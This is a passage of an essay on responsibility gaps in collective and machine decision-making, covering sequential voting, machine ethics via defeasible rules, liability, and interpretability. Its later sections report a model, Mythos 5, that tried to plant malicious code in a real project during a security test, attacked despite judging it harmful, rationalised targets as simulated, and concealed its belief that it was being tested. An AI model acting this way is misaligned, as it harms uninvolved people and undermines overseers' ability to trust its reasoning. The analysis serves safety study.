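Another way to prevent failures of coordination is to have people act one after another. Jiang and Naumov (2025) study this in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. Like the 2023 stit definitions, their strict definition of responsibility requires that the agent could have ruled out the outcome. They use "gap" for what Duijf calls a void. They also study the opposite problem, *diffusion*, where several agents are responsible and can each blame the others.

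In their example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition that requires a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. They dress without consulting each other, choose three different colours and are out of the competition. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann dresses first, followed by Bob and then Charles, either man can match her colour, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann dresses last, only she can create a match, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

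Voting in turn does not always prevent a responsibility gap, as the hiring committee shows. Suppose A, B and C announce the votes in the table in that order. A could not have guaranteed a rejection, but B and C could each have done so by voting no on research, so both are responsible. If A and B had voted yes on everything, C could not have stopped the invitation. Neither A nor B could have guaranteed a rejection either, so no member would be responsible.

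Jiang and Naumov use clemency as an example of a persistent gap. In many US states, the governor can spare a prisoner on death row only with the support of a board. Suppose the board refuses, the prisoner is executed and later turns out to have been innocent. On the strict definition, nobody is responsible, because the governor could not overrule the board, and the board could not have guaranteed a rescue when the governor might also have refused.

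That is hard to accept, since the board's refusal settled what would happen to the prisoner. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2024) gives a second definition that fits such cases better. Under this definition, an agent is responsible if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, never lost that power and removed the last chance of any other outcome. The board meets all three conditions.

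Shi also proved that adding enough levels of higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for whether someone is responsible, removes every gap. If the board had supported the petition, the governor would either have spared the prisoner or been responsible for the death. The board could therefore have prevented the gap, so it is responsible for the gap. Shi's proof applies to agents who take turns and see the earlier moves, so it does not cover the footballers' case.

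Finding gaps by computer is difficult. A program must check that *for every* combination of choices that breaks the rule, *some* agent had an action that would have kept it, *whatever* the later agents did. Jiang and Naumov proved that this problem is complete for the class Π₃, which most computer scientists believe puts it well beyond efficient algorithms. Checking for diffusion is complete for the lower class Π₂. Surprisingly, so is checking that a procedure has neither problem, which makes the combined check easier than checking for gaps alone.

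These results assume that a compact formula describes the procedure. Shi observed that a computer can quickly check for gaps if someone writes out the full tree of possible choices. The tree can be exponentially large in the number of agents, though this hardly matters for a small committee.

### When some members are machines

Much of this also applies to teams of people and machines. The theorem about monotonic rules holds no matter who casts the votes, and Jiang and Naumov explicitly have human and artificial agents in mind. A hospital that lets two doctors and a program vote on a treatment could still choose a monotonic rule, fix the order of voting or adopt a plan in advance.

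The assumption that each member can be responsible at all may not carry over to machines. Braham and van Hees require that a responsible agent can act intentionally, plan and tell right from wrong, which is why sleepwalkers are not responsible for the mess they make. Braham and van Hees assume that all members of the group meet this condition, but it is controversial whether any machine does.

If machines do not bear responsibility, a procedure with no responsibility voids on paper may still have them in practice. Suppose a program replaces A on the hiring committee. An invitation always makes at least two members responsible, so at least one of them is a person. But if programs replace both A and B, they can outvote C even if C votes no on everything. Under the theorem, only the two programs are then responsible.

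This generalises, because Duijf and Van De Putte also proved that under majority voting, a procedure without voids always makes a majority of the members responsible. So if a committee has an odd number of members and fewer than half are machines, at least one responsible member is human, though that person may have contributed little to the decision.

Machines also make it less safe to assume that nobody can predict the other votes. If the farm experts could run a program beforehand to see how it would answer, they might know which of their own votes would save the policy. They could then no longer argue that changing their vote might have backfired. But someone who relies on a program with a good record has a justified belief even when the program is wrong, and Duijf's analysis would then often excuse her.

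Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. A person would then be responsible for every vote. But the owner did not cast the vote, and if the program keeps learning, as Matthias's elevator does, she may have been unable to predict it. That raises the question of whether she should have given the program a vote.

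## Should machines reason about right and wrong themselves?

Broersen's team wanted machines to do some moral reasoning of their own, to prepare them for settings where moral and legal norms apply. Broersen's project page described this as giving machines "a sense of responsibility", but REINS (2014) reserved responsibility itself for human operators and designers.

### Rules that give way

The machine ethics proposal in the project's final report, published on CORDIS, starts from defeasible rules, which hold by default but give way to a stronger rule or an exception. Each rule has a weight used to settle conflicts, and the weights change in response to "moral feedback" from people around the system.

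An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose a self-driving car has two rules:

- Do not cross a solid line (weight 6).
- Make way for an ambulance (weight 4).

An ambulance comes up behind the car on a narrow road, where the car can make way only by crossing a solid line. The first rule outweighs the second, so the car stays in its lane and the ambulance has to wait. People complain, and each complaint adds 1 to the weight of the second rule. After three complaints that rule has a weight of 7, so the car crosses the line the next time.

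The car would now also cross the line when a lorry is coming the other way. Changing the weights cannot fix this, because the same two rules conflict whether or not the road is clear, and the car always follows the heavier one. It needs a better rule, and for this the REINS team pointed to inductive logic programming, a technique from the 1990s that learns rules from positive and negative examples. Crossing on an empty road is a positive example and crossing in front of a lorry is a negative one, so the program narrows the rule to making way for an ambulance if nothing is coming. If people also approve when the car crosses for a fire engine, the program can generalise the rule to all emergency vehicles.

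This approach is attractive because people can read the result. After an accident, an investigator could look up which rule took priority and, if the system keeps a record, whose feedback gave it so much weight. But the final report does not explain how the car would recognise an ambulance or whose feedback should count. With feedback from enough impatient passengers, a car could learn to give little weight to the rule against crossing solid lines.

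The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the team's plan to trace blame to a system's designers. If feedback from strangers sets the weights, the designers did not choose them, and the car starts to resemble Matthias's elevator. Readable rules make it easier to reconstruct what happened, but the blame may be spread across many people who each complained once.

Joris Graff worked out part of the idea in *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), a Utrecht thesis that Broersen supervised. Graff builds on Horty's view that a moral reason is the premise of a defeasible rule. He assigns numbers to both statements and rules, which allows reasons to add up. In the driving example, an ambulance (weight 4) and a passenger in labour (weight 3) could together outweigh the solid line, though neither could alone.

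Graff also noticed that his logic resembles an artificial neural network. He therefore sketches how a program could learn the weights of its moral rules with the usual training method for such networks, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it slightly. According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, the rules stay fixed and only their weights come from human input. This covers the first half of the REINS proposal but not the learning of new rules.

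### Machines that could do wrong

Sjur Dyrkolbotn, a logician and qualified lawyer who was a postdoc on REINS, studied what would make a machine an ethical agent. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) starts from a distinction by the philosopher James Moor. A machine is *implicitly* ethical if it meets people's expectations because it cannot violate them. An *explicitly* ethical machine can judge for itself whether an action is acceptable, but might get this wrong.

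People sometimes want explicit agency. A car may have to break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues doubt that anyone could write rules precise enough to cover every such case in advance. Important norms tend to be vague, and they work because those who follow them can use their own judgement.

Moor distinguished the two kinds of machine by how they reason internally. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues thought this was useless for regulators, because complex systems are too opaque, and proposed a test for outside observers. A machine is explicitly ethical if it meets two conditions:

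1. The best available theory for predicting its behaviour sorts its options into ethical and unethical ones.
2. Nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical one.

They also put the distinction into symbols. Let A be the set of actions open to the machine, G the permitted ones, and C those that would show that the machine is defective. No permitted action would show a defect. For an implicitly ethical machine, every wrong action would show a defect, because the manufacturer has promised that it will not happen. An explicitly ethical machine has at least one wrong action that would not show a defect, written (A \ G) \ C ≠ ∅, so no machine can be both in the same situation.

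Whether a machine can reason about right and wrong affects who is liable for the harm it does. If a toaster electrocutes someone, it has malfunctioned, and ordinary product liability law applies. The same law covers a robotic floor cleaner that pushes a toddler down the stairs, if it cannot reason about toddlers and its maker said so. But if the cleaner normally avoids toddlers by weighing the consequences of its actions, and one day pushes one anyway, it is not clearly defective. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would then ask whether it had a good excuse, much as a court asks whether a person took due care. The blame might fall on the company that supplied the ethical reasoning component, or on the machine as a legal stand-in for several parties.

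By this test, if a car has fixed rules and weights and its maker can guarantee what it will do, the car is only implicitly ethical, even if its rules refer to morality. Once it learns from feedback on the road, its maker can no longer guarantee its behaviour, and the car may become an explicit ethical agent. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think it is then not always appropriate to look for human causes behind its decisions. Success in machine ethics would therefore make REINS's method of tracing blame to designers less applicable.

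That conclusion depends on treating unpredictability as a sign of autonomy, which is questionable. On that view, a floor cleaner would lose its explicit ethical agency if its manufacturer improved it until it provably never harmed a toddler. A manufacturer who knew little about its product would also have a better defence against product liability than one who had tested it thoroughly. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues see the danger of a liability gap, but they worry that making manufacturers pay regardless of fault would discourage work on ethical machines and shield the technology from scrutiny.

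### Responsibility, rights and agency

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2019) shares the REINS team's premise that only people can be responsible. Like the team, he doesn't argue for it, but he explains what it rests on. Matthias's conditions of control and knowledge go back to Aristotle, and Coeckelbergh assumes that AI lacks the freedom and awareness needed to meet them.

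It does not settle which people are responsible. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the test among those who might be responsible. The fault may also lie in a sensor rather than the AI. He adds that responsibility is owed to the people a decision affects, who can demand reasons for it. A checker that printed the responsible person's name would not give them those reasons.

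REINS lists talks at its closing symposium by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson ("Who is responsible for AI?") and the philosopher David Gunkel ("The Other Question: From Responsibility to Rights"). Bryson is known for arguing that robots are artefacts whose makers and owners must answer for them, and Gunkel for taking seriously the question of whether machines could have rights. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because rights do not require responsibility. A newborn baby has rights but is responsible for nothing, so a machine could in principle have rights while its owner took all the blame.

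Agency does not require responsibility either. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency. But he sees them as collaborating with people who supervise them, which makes a responsibility gap less likely. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts this "supervised agency" but prefers to treat the robots as instruments that people use. On either view, we should look for the responsible party among the people in charge. This works better for a car with an attentive driver than for an anti-missile system, one of Coeckelbergh's examples, which has to react before anyone can intervene.

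Nyholm's work is a Utrecht counterpart to REINS rather than a part of it. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA Lecture by Sven Nyholm* describes him as an associate professor at Utrecht's Ethics Institute, and he has since become a professor in Munich. REINS's lists of members do not mention the institute. The only documented link between the two is the Department of Philosophy and Religious Studies, which houses the institute and hosted REINS in its later years.

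### Can machines learn ethics from data?

The REINS team was confident that symbolic methods would work better than data-driven ones. REINS's *Closing Conference* calls responsibility "too abstract and precarious a notion" for a machine to learn from data, although the team was interested in combining the two approaches. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* had left the matter open, suggesting that conventional programming is perhaps the best way to give a robot ethical knowledge but that training a neural network might work too.

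Large language models have since followed the second route, learning to discuss harm, blame and excuses mainly from text and human feedback. They often do it well. If learning what responsibility is means being able to discuss it sensibly, the team was too pessimistic.

Graff thinks more is needed. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he argues that people have moral reasons because they share a form of life, in which they learn from each other and hold each other responsible. Current and foreseeable AI systems do not share it. He also doubts that they can reliably behave *as if* they had moral reasons, because this takes skill in noticing what matters, and nobody can write that skill down as rules. In the driving example, the rule about ambulances does not help a car that fails to notice the private car behind it with its lights flashing and someone bleeding on the back seat.

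This objection applies to rules at least as much as to learning. Graff therefore recommends his logic only for limited domains, where designers have a better chance of listing in advance what matters.

### Reading a trained model's intentions

An investigator can trace blame in the way the final report proposed only by knowing what the system intended. Broersen's most serious category, motivational responsibility, also requires that the agent acted intentionally. The team concluded that establishing intent requires a symbolic system, whose intentions people can look up. The internal state of a neural network, by contrast, is a long list of numbers called activations.

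Researchers can now translate some of these numbers into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Both are rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction is. When the researchers examined Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

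Such tools have become more important because models' written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. His team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

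So the final report was too strict in tying the whole enterprise to symbolic programming. An investigator can get evidence of what a trained model believed and was trying to do. But this evidence is like a witness statement, and a theorem prover can't do much with it because it lacks the exact set of situations that Ramírez Abarca's logic uses to define an intention. Graff would object even to the comparison with a witness, because he argues that the main accounts of acting for a reason do not apply to AI systems, so explaining their outputs by their "reasons" is misleading. An investigator could reply that a description is useful if it helps predict what the model will do, whatever one calls it.

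It is harder to trace the intention back to the designer, because nobody at the company wrote it into the model. Lindsey's team looks for the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and might find that a certain kind of training produced it. To blame the people who chose that training, one would also have to show that they could have foreseen the result.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

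Machine ethics assumes that a system that judges an act to be wrong will not do it. An incident in July 2026 put this in doubt. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but treated the incident as serious.

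Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 could make the right moral judgement, but that judgement did not control what it did. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though less markedly.

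Another possible explanation is that Mythos 5 did not think it was harming anyone, since it often reasoned during the task that its targets were simulated. But the researchers found its arguments that they were simulated invalid. Anthropic identified the same pattern when it investigated other incidents. It described one problem as biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet, and the other as "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

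Recklessness is also one of Broersen's grades of culpability. Suppose such an attack succeeds, and the model could not tell the real situation from a harmless simulation. Under his formulas, the model did not knowingly do harm, but it violated the obligation not to act recklessly because it did not know that its choice was safe. This result is sensible, although the same formula was too harsh on the ignorant train passenger. However, a model that made an honest mistake would also count as reckless, because the logic takes an agent's knowledge as given and cannot represent whether the agent ignored the evidence.

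One advantage of a system of the kind REINS proposed is that its rules would select its actions, so it could not classify an act as forbidden and then do it, barring programming errors. But a rule against attacking real people applies only if the system recognises that they are real. A system that mistook real people for simulations would attack them while following its rules. This is Graff's problem of noticing what matters, and weighting the rules differently would not solve it.

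A model's stated reasons may not help much either. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warned in 2018 that a machine could produce ethical reasons for nearly everything it did without those reasons explaining its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. They advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning indicates that it thought the situation was simulated.

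### Warnings about AI

The final report opens by discussing warnings that AI might take over or even eliminate humanity. The team believed these warnings "have no ground" because they "vastly overestimate what AI is and will be capable of". It thought the danger was that people who overestimate AI would be tempted to hand over responsibilities to machines that cannot handle them.

The team dismissed warnings that AI will take over because they thought it would never be capable enough, and that reason is now weak. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a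 computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This does not show that AI will take over, since that also depends on what such systems would do with their abilities and how well people control them.

On its blog, the REINS project doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", but said that the tendency to outsource responsibilities is worrying even without one. People can delegate carelessly to any machine, but they may be more likely to do so with a capable one, because someone who has watched a system do brilliant work may assume that it will also respect the limits of its task. Mythos 5, for example, was a highly capable model, yet it attacked people outside the test.

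Another post on the blog describes traffic-light buttons that give pedestrians a feeling of control but have no effect on the lights. A person who approves an AI system's decisions faster than anyone could check them may likewise feel in control without affecting the decisions.
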